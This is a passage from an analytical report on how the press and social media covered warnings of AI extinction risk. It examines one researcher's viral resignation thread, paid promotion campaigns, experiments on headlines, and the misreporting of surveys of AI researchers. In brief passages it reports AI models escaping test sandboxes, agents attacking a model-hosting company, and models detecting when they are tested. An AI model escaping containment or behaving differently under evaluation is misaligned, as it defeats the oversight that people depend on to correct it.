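Readers of the shortened version therefore saw a claim more than twice as alarming as the one Hubinger made. This distortion is small compared with inventing a panic, which the press has been accused of, but unlike that accusation, it can be checked against the original post.

### Why this thread spread so far

Gizmodo describes Coxon as having been an obscure researcher before that week, so nearly all of the reach must have come from reposts, X's recommendations and people who arrived through the news, rather than from his own followers.

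Ranking alone can't explain why Coxon's thread did so much better than Leike's and Sharma's posts, because X had a ranked feed all three times. A change in the ranking formula could explain it, and X's published weights did change between 2023 and August 2026. But Sharma's post got its million views only seven months before Coxon's thread, so the change would have to be both large and recent.

A large difference in reach does not require a large cause, however. Suppose that $s$ people see a post at the start, and that every view leads to $R$ further views through reposts and recommendations, where $R$ is less than 1. The total is then

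$$\frac{s}{1-R}$$

With a starting audience of 100,000, the post gets about 6 million views if every 1,000 views lead to another 984. If they lead to 999.4 instead, it gets about 167 million, so raising the rate of spread by less than 2% multiplies the total by about 27. A starting audience of 2.7 million at the lower rate would produce about the same total. The model is crude, since it treats repeat views like first ones and assumes that the rate never changes. But it shows why we can't tell from the final count whether a post started with a larger audience or was slightly more shareable.

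Early reposts by large accounts would fit the second possibility in the model, a large starting audience. Lichtenberg says that the accounts that happen to share a post first can decide whether it takes off, but he does not identify any in this case. The only detailed timings come from MindStudio's *The Anthropic Whistleblower Post*, a software company's blog post that gets Coxon's surname wrong. It alleges that staff at AI policy groups reposted the thread within about ten minutes. Even if they did, their audiences might have been small, and the blog post gives no figures.

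Hubinger's support is a better-documented difference. Axios thought it made the warning "vastly more explosive". It meant that the warning had the backing of someone who still led a team at the company, as well as a departing employee, and his reply gave journalists a number to quote. But Hubinger may have replied partly because the thread was already spreading.

Lichtenberg's main explanation is that the public had turned against AI companies because of data centres. He cites polls from before the thread in which at least 71% of respondents opposed a data centre in their own area, and other polling that shows opinion turning in February and March 2026. An angry audience might well share an accusation against AI companies, even one that never mentions electricity bills. But the two earlier posts fit this explanation badly. Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning, yet got about a sixth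 of the views Leike got in 2024, when hardly anyone was protesting about data centres. The comparison isn't decisive, because Leike was better known.

Coxon told *Wired* that the attention his resignation received was "basically a question of timing". He pointed to recent cases in which AI models had escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test them. The newsletter Obsolete likewise thought the news media were already primed by the revelation that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Coxon had cited this attack in his thread as a warning shot.

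An open letter from July 2026 suggests that neither data centres nor security incidents fully explain the September response. After two OpenAI models reportedly escaped a sandbox, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic. The public was already hostile and the escape was fresh news, but Lichtenberg found that the political response did not match September's. The letter lacked other things that Coxon had, including a personal sacrifice and the words "kill us all". More incidents had also come to light by September.

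X could test most of these explanations with records it presumably keeps.

| Explanation | What X's records should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Ranking | Users of the ranked feed were much likelier to see the thread than similar users of the chronological feed |
| Early reposts | A few accounts that shared it in the first hour led to most of the later views |
| Colleagues' support | Reposts per 1,000 views rose after Hubinger's reply |
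| Hostility to data centres | Users who had already posted against data centres shared it at a higher rate than others |
| Security incidents | Users who had read about the incidents shared it at a higher rate than similar users who had not |
| News coverage | Views jumped when articles and programmes appeared |

Researchers would need the same records for Leike's and Sharma's posts, because a pattern all three share can't explain the difference between them. They would also need precise hourly figures, because *The Wall Street Journal*'s story, the thread and Hubinger's reply all came within one evening, and daily totals wouldn't separate them.

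Some uncertainty would remain even then, because people who post about data centres may also follow AI news closely, and either habit could lead them to share the thread. To avoid this problem, X would have had to run an experiment at the time, such as withholding recommendations of the thread from a random group of users.

### Paid promotion and organised campaigns

The accusations about Coxon's thread concern who prepared its launch and who had funded him years earlier. No one has published evidence that anyone paid to promote the thread.

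*Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a Pirate Wires post copied to the forum Free Republic, reports, citing unnamed sources, that the public relations firm DEY. booked Coxon's interviews. The firm represents many prominent people in AI safety, and Coxon had insisted that he was not working with outside organisations. One source also said that the firm had booked interviews for Nate Soares, co-author of a book predicting that superintelligence would kill everyone, to coincide with the resignation. If the sources are right, public relations professionals helped get the story onto television, but that would not explain the 115 million views in a day on X.

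Goertzel, an AI researcher who wants to build AGI himself, reports that Coxon held a fellowship in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology. In 2022 Coxon reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 from a foundation that supports effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has funded much work on AI risk. Goertzel concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip". He concludes that Coxon was worried about AI before he joined a lab, timed his exit for effect, and had a network ready to help.

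The first part of that conclusion matters for the coverage because fears a researcher brought to the job are different evidence from fears he acquired there, and readers should know which he had. But a scholarship four years earlier is poor evidence that anyone organised the resignation, and Goertzel himself thinks Coxon's fears are sincere.

Obsolete rejects the idea of a fake grassroots campaign altogether. It argues that if such a campaign could get 100 million views in a day, the AI industry would have a better image. This is a good argument against the claim that the popularity was bought, but a weaker one against the claim that there was a modest amount of organisation at the start, which the model above suggests could make a great difference.

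The response to the thread may have been organised too. Johnston, who writes for a watchdog critical of AI companies, used keyword searches to collect over 10,000 tweets from dozens of accounts that attacked AI safety advocates. He sorted the tweets into nine types of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". All nine spiked immediately after the resignation. Many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups funded by the AI industry, although some belonged to commentators with no known ties.

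Johnston searched for people who were promoting the attacks, so his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry's allies. A tie to a company also doesn't show that someone was paid, and people with similar views often post the same thing on the same day without being told to. Johnston concedes that his own side also has many well-funded groups trying to spread warnings about AI.

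The evidence of payment is stronger for other campaigns. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, from the same watchdog, found that over more than a year, over 80 influencers on X had likely received money to share articles favourable to the AI industry. Some of the articles attacked "AI doomers", and most of the posts did not mention a sponsor. One post named its sponsor as Build American AI, a group connected to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

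*Wired* had reported on the same group in the spring. According to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, the group's campaign paid influencers to promote American AI and warn about China's. Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against large technology companies, added that the campaign courted left-of-centre influencers with audiences geared towards "left-leaning female lifestyle and family". It also said that the advertisements did not disclose their funders.

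Groups that warn about AI also pay creators, as ControlAI's YouTube collaboration shows. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026 that AI safety groups mostly approached science educators and people who already posted about AI, including the hosts of the YouTube channel Veritasium. An established creator's audience would have watched a video on almost any subject, so view counts for these videos don't measure public interest in the risk of extinction from AI.

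TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that in August 2026 X suspended suspected Chinese fake accounts that had posted cartoons against American data centres, a subject related to AI risk. X released little detail about the accounts, and nothing connects them to Coxon's thread.

All these kinds of paid posts make it harder to judge public opinion from posts on X. A user who sees ten attacks on "doomers" and ten warnings of extinction can't tell how many of the twenty authors would have posted without being paid.

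### Did the coverage exaggerate or understate the danger?

Journalists covering the thread did not always distinguish the claim that AI could kill everyone within years from the claim that many of the people who build it believe this. A reporter can check the second claim by asking those people, but nobody can check the first that way.

Bode calls the episode a "work of fiction" that the industry and the press created together. In his view, talk of doom lets companies overstate what their software can do, makes it easier to pass laws that protect them from competitors, and draws attention away from present harms. He complains that Coxon and others gave no evidence, yet *The New York Times* presented Coxon to listeners as a brave rebel. A commentary in Fortune (2026) complained more mildly that Coxon had shared no emails, screenshots or specific cases of managers ignoring a warning, and had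 not proposed any legislation.

The complaint about evidence is fair. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but that he was worried about what the race would lead to. His account is evidence of his colleagues' fears more than of any wrongdoing, although the word "whistleblower" in Axios' headline suggests the opposite. Axios also admitted that the insiders' warnings were vague and "impossible to validate or appraise", but printed them because its reporters had spoken to dozens of people at the companies and found them increasingly frightened.

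Bode is less accurate about what Coxon claimed. He describes Coxon's main concern as software that has already "gone sentient" and escaped control. The thread is about systems that will "soon" be superhuman, and it never uses the words "sentient" or "conscious". Coxon did tell Axios that models know when they are being tested, but a model can detect a test without being conscious. Bode says some news outlets told their audiences that software had gained human-level awareness. If they did, they exaggerated Coxon's claim, and Bode attributes the exaggeration to Coxon.

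The evidence on motives is mixed. Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of that company, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. Hubinger posted weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, and many people suspected that his post was fear marketing. It would be unusual marketing, since Hubinger told future shareholders that the company had no plan for controlling the product it was racing to build. But a company can benefit from a warning it didn't plan, and Amodei's agreement did Anthropic little harm while it kept building.

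Ball was dismayed that journalists hardly asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. His criticism does not depend on anyone's motives. He thinks the industry spent years teaching the public to see its engineers as geniuses whose creations nobody else can understand. He also thinks the dispute is about who counts as an expert, and that arguing about whether the risk is 1% or 10% already concedes too much.

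He understates his opponents' expertise when he calls both of them "mere foot soldiers", because Hubinger leads the team that works on this problem. But knowing how to train a model is different from knowing how governments, companies and other people will respond to it, and a forecast of extinction depends on both. Journalists could have put Hubinger's estimate to specialists outside the companies. *Newsnight* put it to Hinton, who had already given a similar estimate.

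Coxon makes the opposite complaint, that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. If so, newspapers that quote them accurately will still understate how worried they are. Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority fits this account, as do the private conversations Axios describes.

Some of Coxon's other statements fit it less well. When a journalist accused him of "doomer posting", he answered that people need only look at the chief executives' public statements. He also told Axios that serious industry leaders were on record as expecting the potential for human extinction. If the leaders have already said so publicly, they can only be hiding how likely they think it is. Coxon also qualifies his thread's most famous sentence by describing many people at OpenAI as not having taken the stakes to heart, so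 "the people building AI" refers to some unknown share of them.

Newspapers sometimes blurred the two claims within a sentence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) described Coxon's concern about the pursuit of "a technology that poses existential risks to humanity". This attributes the concern to him, but a hurried reader could take the words about existential risks as the newspaper's own judgement. In April the Inquirer had written that most AI experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. The two articles don't strictly contradict each other, since Axios pointed out that nobody was calling today's AI an imminent threat of that kind, but someone who read both could conclude that the experts had changed their minds over the summer.

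Researchers could test Coxon's complaint by anonymously asking people at the labs for their own p(doom) and for the figure they would give a reporter. If the private figures were higher, the news would be understating what insiders believe. Ball could accept that result and still object that reporters were asking the wrong people.

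## Experiments and panel studies: what exposure does to beliefs

Warnings about AI catastrophe make people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, at least immediately afterwards. There is little evidence that the warnings make people less worried about the harm AI does now. These findings come from three experiments with headlines, a Dutch study that surveyed the same people repeatedly during 2023, and a survey at one public event. Researchers know much less about how coverage affects what people believe others think.

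### Experiments with headlines

Natasha Lennard's objection that predictions of doom distract from present harms is common. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of doom distract individual readers from present harms.

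The three studies recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific, with samples balanced for ideology and gender. No one took part in more than one study. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Participants in the treatment groups saw five headlines, each with a short opening text. One group read only about existential threats, another only about immediate harms, and a third only about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

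Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three questions: how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The questions differed between studies because Hoes and Gilardi realised after Study 1 that the capability question might mix up likelihood and impact.

They preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of the effects were real, three or four would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, so they corrected for the number of tests. The table gives the effects of the existential headlines in points on each scale. An asterisk marks those that remained significant after the correction.

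| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
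| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. In Study 1 they also raised the ratings for immediate harm, the opposite of what we would expect if existential warnings distracted people from immediate harms. Perhaps people who read about AI destroying humanity also conclude that AI is powerful enough to do other kinds of damage.

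The best evidence for distraction comes from Study 2, where reading about existential threats lowered people's ratings of how much impact immediate harms would have if they happened. The drop of 0.42 points narrowly missed significance after the correction (adjusted P = 0.051). But Study 3 found a small rise instead. Its P value implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so the result is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than about 0.2 points. A small distraction effect is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

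In Study 3, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal, which is strange if they took the existential risks literally. The impact ratings may therefore be a crude measure, and the drop in Study 2 was also in impact ratings.

### What the experiments leave open

Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of worry about AI, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about discrimination. But participants could give every risk a high rating, whereas a voter with one vote or a donor with $100 has to choose. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings.

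The experiments also tested only a single exposure. Someone who sees warnings of extinction every week for a year might grow more worried, or might stop noticing them. Emma Hoes's summary in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* is more cautious than the article's title. She says that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

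Study participants can rate every AI risk as serious, but a front page has room for only a few stories, and a committee can't hold hearings on superintelligence and facial recognition in the same hour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments weigh against distraction in individuals, but considers it an open question what they imply for funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

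*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) evaluates this institutional form of the argument. The argument requires that talk of existential risk makes politicians focus on future developments, and that this focus draws attention away from present harms. The paper finds both steps largely unsupported. It relies partly on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring present harms despite growing interest in existential risk.

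This is reasonable evidence that present harms kept getting attention, but weaker evidence that talk of extinction took no attention away from them, because attention to AI of every kind grew after ChatGPT's release. Suppose legislators held 10 hearings on present harms one year and 20 the next, when they also held 10 on extinction. Without the talk of extinction, they might have held 25 hearings on present harms in the second year, or only 15 if the extinction warnings had drawn their attention to AI in general.

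Some legislators have made the distraction argument themselves. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. Legislators who say this have evidently heard the warnings and still keep present harms in mind, though they may not be typical.

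### Ten months of ChatGPT news in the Netherlands

Experiments control what people read but last only a few minutes. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, gave up that control to follow people for longer. A moral panic is public alarm that grows quickly and out of proportion to the actual threat. In many theories, the press plays a large part in starting such panics, but few researchers had compared news coverage with its readers' opinions.

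Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT, published by 11 Dutch news organisations between January and October 2023. They used a language model to classify each sentence about ChatGPT as positive, negative or neutral. They also surveyed a panel of Dutch adults several times over the same period. After removing careless respondents, they had 1,212 people early in the year and 750 in the last round, in September and October.

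To estimate how much ChatGPT news each person had come across, they combined the person's reading habits with each outlet's output:

$$E=\ln\sum_i d_i n_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of days a week the person used outlet $i$, and $n_i$ is the number of articles about ChatGPT that the outlet published in the four weeks before the survey. If a newspaper published 20 such articles and a website published 10, someone who read the newspaper six days a week and the website two days a week would have a total of 140 before taking the logarithm. To analyze tone, the researchers also weighted each outlet by how positive or negative its articles were.

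The share of respondents who had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% in January and February to 88% in the autumn, and people who came across more news learned about it sooner. Among those who had not heard of it by one survey, the predicted share who would hear of it by the next was 54% for people with high news exposure (one standard deviation above average) and 45% for people with low exposure (one standard deviation below). Some of the rise may have come from the survey itself, because answering questions about ChatGPT makes people aware of it.

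Dubèl and colleagues found no moral panic in the news or among the public. Articles did not become more negative, and the share of negative sentences fell. People were slightly pessimistic about ChatGPT throughout. On a scale from 1 (it will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), their average answer was 3.58 at the start and 3.59 at the end.

The tone of the news people followed did not detectably affect their views either. The estimated effect of negative news was −0.01 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so the study could have missed an effect as small as those in many of the social-media experiments. The measure of exposure is also rough, because it relies on what people said at the start of the study about a typical week and assumes that regular readers of a newspaper saw its articles about ChatGPT. Errors in measuring exposure usually make a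 real effect look smaller. However, the same measure did predict who learned about ChatGPT, so it must have captured some real differences in exposure.

This result fits the idea that news makes people aware of a subject more easily than it changes what they think about it. But it does not show that the press never causes panics, because, as Dubèl and colleagues point out, a study of a period without a panic can't show what newspapers do during one.

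The study also provides little evidence about the effect of extinction warnings. The researchers searched for the word "ChatGPT", so they would have missed articles on superintelligence that did not mention ChatGPT. The one-sentence statement on extinction came out in May 2023, between the March–April and July–August surveys. Since the measure of exposure covered only the four weeks before each survey, it probably left out most of the coverage of the statement. The average view of ChatGPT's effect on society was slightly more positive in the summer (3.54) than in the spring (3.32), so that coverage does not seem to have left a lasting fear of ChatGPT, though people may still have become more afraid of future AI.

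### One evening at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Nate Soares co-wrote. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, both drawing out his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026), *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, describes a survey the two men ran before and after the event.

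Kestin and Soares asked attendees how likely it was that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. Attendees chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%, and Kestin and Soares averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. Eighty-nine attendees answered both surveys.

Their average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because a median can jump a whole range when only a few people change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher answer after the event, and 6 gave a lower one.

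AI researchers who had answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2% and a median of 5%. The audience was 34 percentage points above the researchers before Soares spoke, and the event added only about 6 points. People who attend an event about a book with that title are likely to be more worried than most. Part of the gap may also come from the wording, since the researchers were not told to assume unimpeded development, and part from more than two years of progress in AI.

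Answers to a question about priorities are further evidence that the audience was self-selected. Before the event, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, while about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey. A journalist who reported the audience's views as typical of Harvard would have misled readers, even if the count was accurate.

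How much people's estimates changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Gave a higher estimate | Gave a lower estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

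People who knew the arguments did not arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, as they should have if they had already taken the arguments into account. Perhaps the effect of hearing the arguments fades, or people who read more about the subject also come across good replies. The newcomers may also have chosen the event because they were already unusually worried. The sample of experts is too small to support a conclusion, since the 20% who lowered their estimates were two people.

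Familiarity is also a doubtful measure here, because Kestin and Soares asked about it only after the event. Someone who had just heard many new arguments might decide that they had known very little beforehand.

The study had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left because they were unconvinced, the measured average rise is too high. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so we also can't tell whether the change lasted.

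Even so, an hour of discussion probably did raise some newcomers' estimates. It also raised newcomers' confidence by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole audience. A long television interview or podcast can put a similar case to an audience that knows little about the subject. The effect on people who did not choose to listen could be smaller or larger than it was at Harvard.

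### What people think others believe

Coverage could also affect what people think others believe, as the misjudgements about toxic posts on Bluesky suggest. The most detailed evidence on AI concerns whether AI systems will ever have subjective experience, rather than extinction. Having subjective experience means perceiving the world from one's own point of view and being able to feel things such as pleasure and pain. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults for *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025).

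Some respondents gave the probability that an AI system with subjective experience would exist by 2034. Others gave the year by which they thought the probability would reach 50%. Everyone was then asked to predict the median answer of each group. The table compares the actual medians with the median predictions.

| What respondents had to predict | Actual answer | AI researchers' prediction | Public's prediction |
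|---|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034, according to AI researchers | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Probability by 2034, according to the public | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Year of 50% probability, according to AI researchers | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 |
| Year of 50% probability, according to the public | 2050 | 2040 | 2050 |

On the question about probability, both groups thought that others expected AI with subjective experience sooner than they really did. The AI researchers overestimated even their own colleagues' median probability by a factor of two. On the question about years, each group's median prediction was right for its own members but 10 to 15 years too early for the other group.

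The form of the question clearly matters. People who have no idea what others think may answer "50%" because it is in the middle of the scale, while a question that asks for a year has no such obvious default. That could explain why the AI researchers misjudged their colleagues on one version and not on the other. It doesn't explain why each group expected the other to give an earlier date. Dreksler and colleagues say it is unclear whether the errors come from the form of the question or from something particular to this subject.

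News coverage could have contributed. In 2022 a Google engineer attracted wide attention by claiming that a chatbot had subjective experience, while the many researchers who disagreed were less newsworthy. But the survey did not compare people who had followed such stories with people who hadn't, so this remains a guess.

An older survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), comes closer to existential risk. In it, 327 active researchers in natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language) said whether they agreed with a series of statements and predicted what share of their field would agree. A substantial minority agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

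The researchers misjudged each other's views on many subjects. For example, a large majority rejected the claim that making existing systems bigger would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but respondents greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues accepted it. Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers get a biased picture of their field because they mix with similar colleagues, and because prominent or controversial people get extra attention on social media and elsewhere. About three quarters of the respondents followed research on Twitter, though few posted there regularly. If specialists can misjudge opinion in their own field, newspaper readers are unlikely to judge it correctly.

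In both surveys, nonresponse bias could make such mistakes look larger than they are. Only about 5% of the researchers in the target group answered the language-processing survey, and 6.2% of the AI researchers who received an invitation answered the one on subjective experience. A prediction could therefore be right about the whole field and still differ from the survey's result.

Researchers may also misunderstand why the public holds its views. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a University College London survey in which AI researchers tended to attribute public distrust of AI to a lack of knowledge. Other research cited in the article suggests that people have nuanced views that do not depend on technical knowledge. A researcher who makes this mistake might explain how chatbots work to people who are worried about how the police or employers will use them.

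No one seems to have asked the public to predict how many AI researchers expect a catastrophe, or asked researchers to predict the public's p(doom). The survey on subjective experience might lead us to expect overestimates, since people thought others held the more dramatic view more strongly than they did. But people consistently underestimate how concerned others are about climate change, according to *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026). People could make either mistake about AI risk, depending on whether they mostly see warnings or jokes about "doomers".

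## Surveys of AI researchers and how they are reported

Most AI researchers who answer surveys put the chance that AI causes human extinction or something comparably bad at 5% or more. Very few name such an outcome as their biggest worry about AI. These findings are compatible, but people often quote only one, as if it settled what experts believe.

### The 2023 survey

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to everyone it could reach who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2,778 responses. AI Impacts had run similar surveys in 2016 and 2022, and it ran another in 2024. Its *FAQ* described the 2024 results as "coming soon", but they do not seem to have been published. The best-known figures on what AI researchers believe are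 therefore three years old.

Respondents answered two questions about outcomes like extinction. In the general question, they assumed that AI would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a direct question about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

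| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| General: extremely bad long-run effect | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Direct: future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Direct: the same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Direct: human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The last two questions both describe narrower events than the second. AI could cause extinction without anyone losing control of it, for example if terrorists used it to design a virus. Extinction through loss of control therefore can't be more likely than extinction through AI in general, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Chance would produce a difference between the means this large less than 1% of the time, so the wording probably caused it. The medians in 2022 showed the same pattern. Perhaps a catastrophe seems more likely when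 the question includes a cause because it is easier to imagine.

The averages also hide a wide spread. For the first version of the direct question, the middle half of the answers covered 19 percentage points. With a median of 5%, this probably means that about a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less and another quarter answered 20% or more. The standard deviation was 23 points, which limits how many of them can have been nearly certain of catastrophe. With a mean of 16.2%, the share who answered 90% or more can be at most

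$$\frac{23^2}{23^2+(90-16.2)^2}\approx 9\%$$

and is probably lower. Near-certainty of doom is therefore an extreme position among AI researchers, while Geoffrey Hinton's 10% to 20% is above the median but not unusual.

The researchers also don't divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. On the general question, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Most of the pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A television debate between an optimist and a "doomer" would give viewers little idea of this, since many researchers could sincerely argue either side.

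### Median, mean and share

Suppose ten researchers give the following probabilities that AI will cause extinction: 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 30% and 90%. An editor could choose from at least three accurate headlines:

- "Typical AI researcher sees 5% risk of extinction" (the median)
- "AI researchers put extinction risk at 15% on average" (the mean is 15.3%)
- "Four in ten AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of extinction"

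One person's answer of 90% accounts for most of the difference between the mean of 15.3% and the median of 5%. Without that answer, the mean falls to 7%, while the median remains 5%. The median better describes a typical researcher, and a few careless or joking answers hardly affect it, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. Someone who trusts all ten equally has a good reason to use the mean, because if they picked one of the ten at random and adopted that person's estimate, it would be 15.3% on average.

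The share in the third headline depends on the cutoff the writer chooses. Six of the ten give at least 5%, four give at least 10%, and two give more than 10%. The difference between "at least" and "more than" matters because people tend to answer in round numbers. Even Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" in one place for a share that their chart defines as 10% or higher. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of their respondents gave at least 10%.

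A fourth headline, "Only 5% of AI researchers see a high risk of extinction", would be false because it presents a probability as a share of people. In the invented example, two of the ten researchers (20%) give a probability of 30% or more. The median would be 5% whether those two answered 30% and 90% or 11% and 12%. In the real survey, about one in ten respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 25% chance.

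Published reports contain milder mistakes with the same figures. BroBible's *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers* said that, according to more than 1,500 researchers, superhuman AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction. No such group agreed on 5%, and the 1,500 figure may come from the 58% of respondents, about 1,560 people, who gave at least 5% on the general question. If so, the article counted researchers who answered 50% or 90% as having answered 5%.

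BroBible's sentence also leaves out disempowerment, as many summaries of the survey do. AI Impacts says nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other catastrophes in mind, and AI Impacts thinks the share that refers to extinction may be small. A headline about extinction could therefore exaggerate researchers' fears even if its number is correct.

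*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, gives the survey's mean of 14.4% but not its median. It also lists estimates from eleven prominent people, which range from under 0.01% to 99.9%. If we take the midpoint wherever the list gives a range, the median of the eleven is 20%, four times the survey's median, and three of the eleven are at 80% or above. The review presents the list as evidence of how much experts disagree, and the list does show the full range of views. But somebody who learned about expert opinion from such a list would think near-certainty of doom far more common than it is, since at least 27% of the people on the list hold a view that at most about a tenth of surveyed researchers share. Choosing famous people with memorable estimates is enough to create this distortion, even if everyone is quoted accurately.

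### Do the questions presuppose doom?

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that the survey's questions presuppose a doom perspective. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also criticised their framing. The questions require a number even from researchers who have never considered extinction likely enough to estimate its probability, and any number above zero then becomes part of a headline about extinction.

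The survey allows a partial test of this objection, because its general question mentions good outcomes as well as bad ones. The mean answer to that question was 9.0%, compared with 14.4% to 19.4% for the direct questions. We would expect the general question to have the higher mean, because it asked people to assume that AI will surpass humans at every task, while the direct questions left open whether it ever will. Asking directly about extinction therefore probably raises some people's answers. But the median was 5% on the general question and on two of the three direct ones, so the objection is much stronger against the mean than against the median.

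Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. This makes it harder to argue that the whole survey steered people towards pessimistic answers, but it doesn't address concerns about the wording of the extinction questions.

An experiment by Karger and colleagues raises a more fundamental doubt, which Grace and colleagues discuss as a limitation of their own work. College graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, which is about the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X".

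AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote 5% when they meant a tiny probability. Someone whose real estimate was 0.0001% and who felt obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents also gave far more than 5%, which can't be a rounded-up version of a tiny number. And if a little reflection on rare events made the risk look negligible, researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should have given lower estimates than those who had not, but their estimates were similar or slightly higher.

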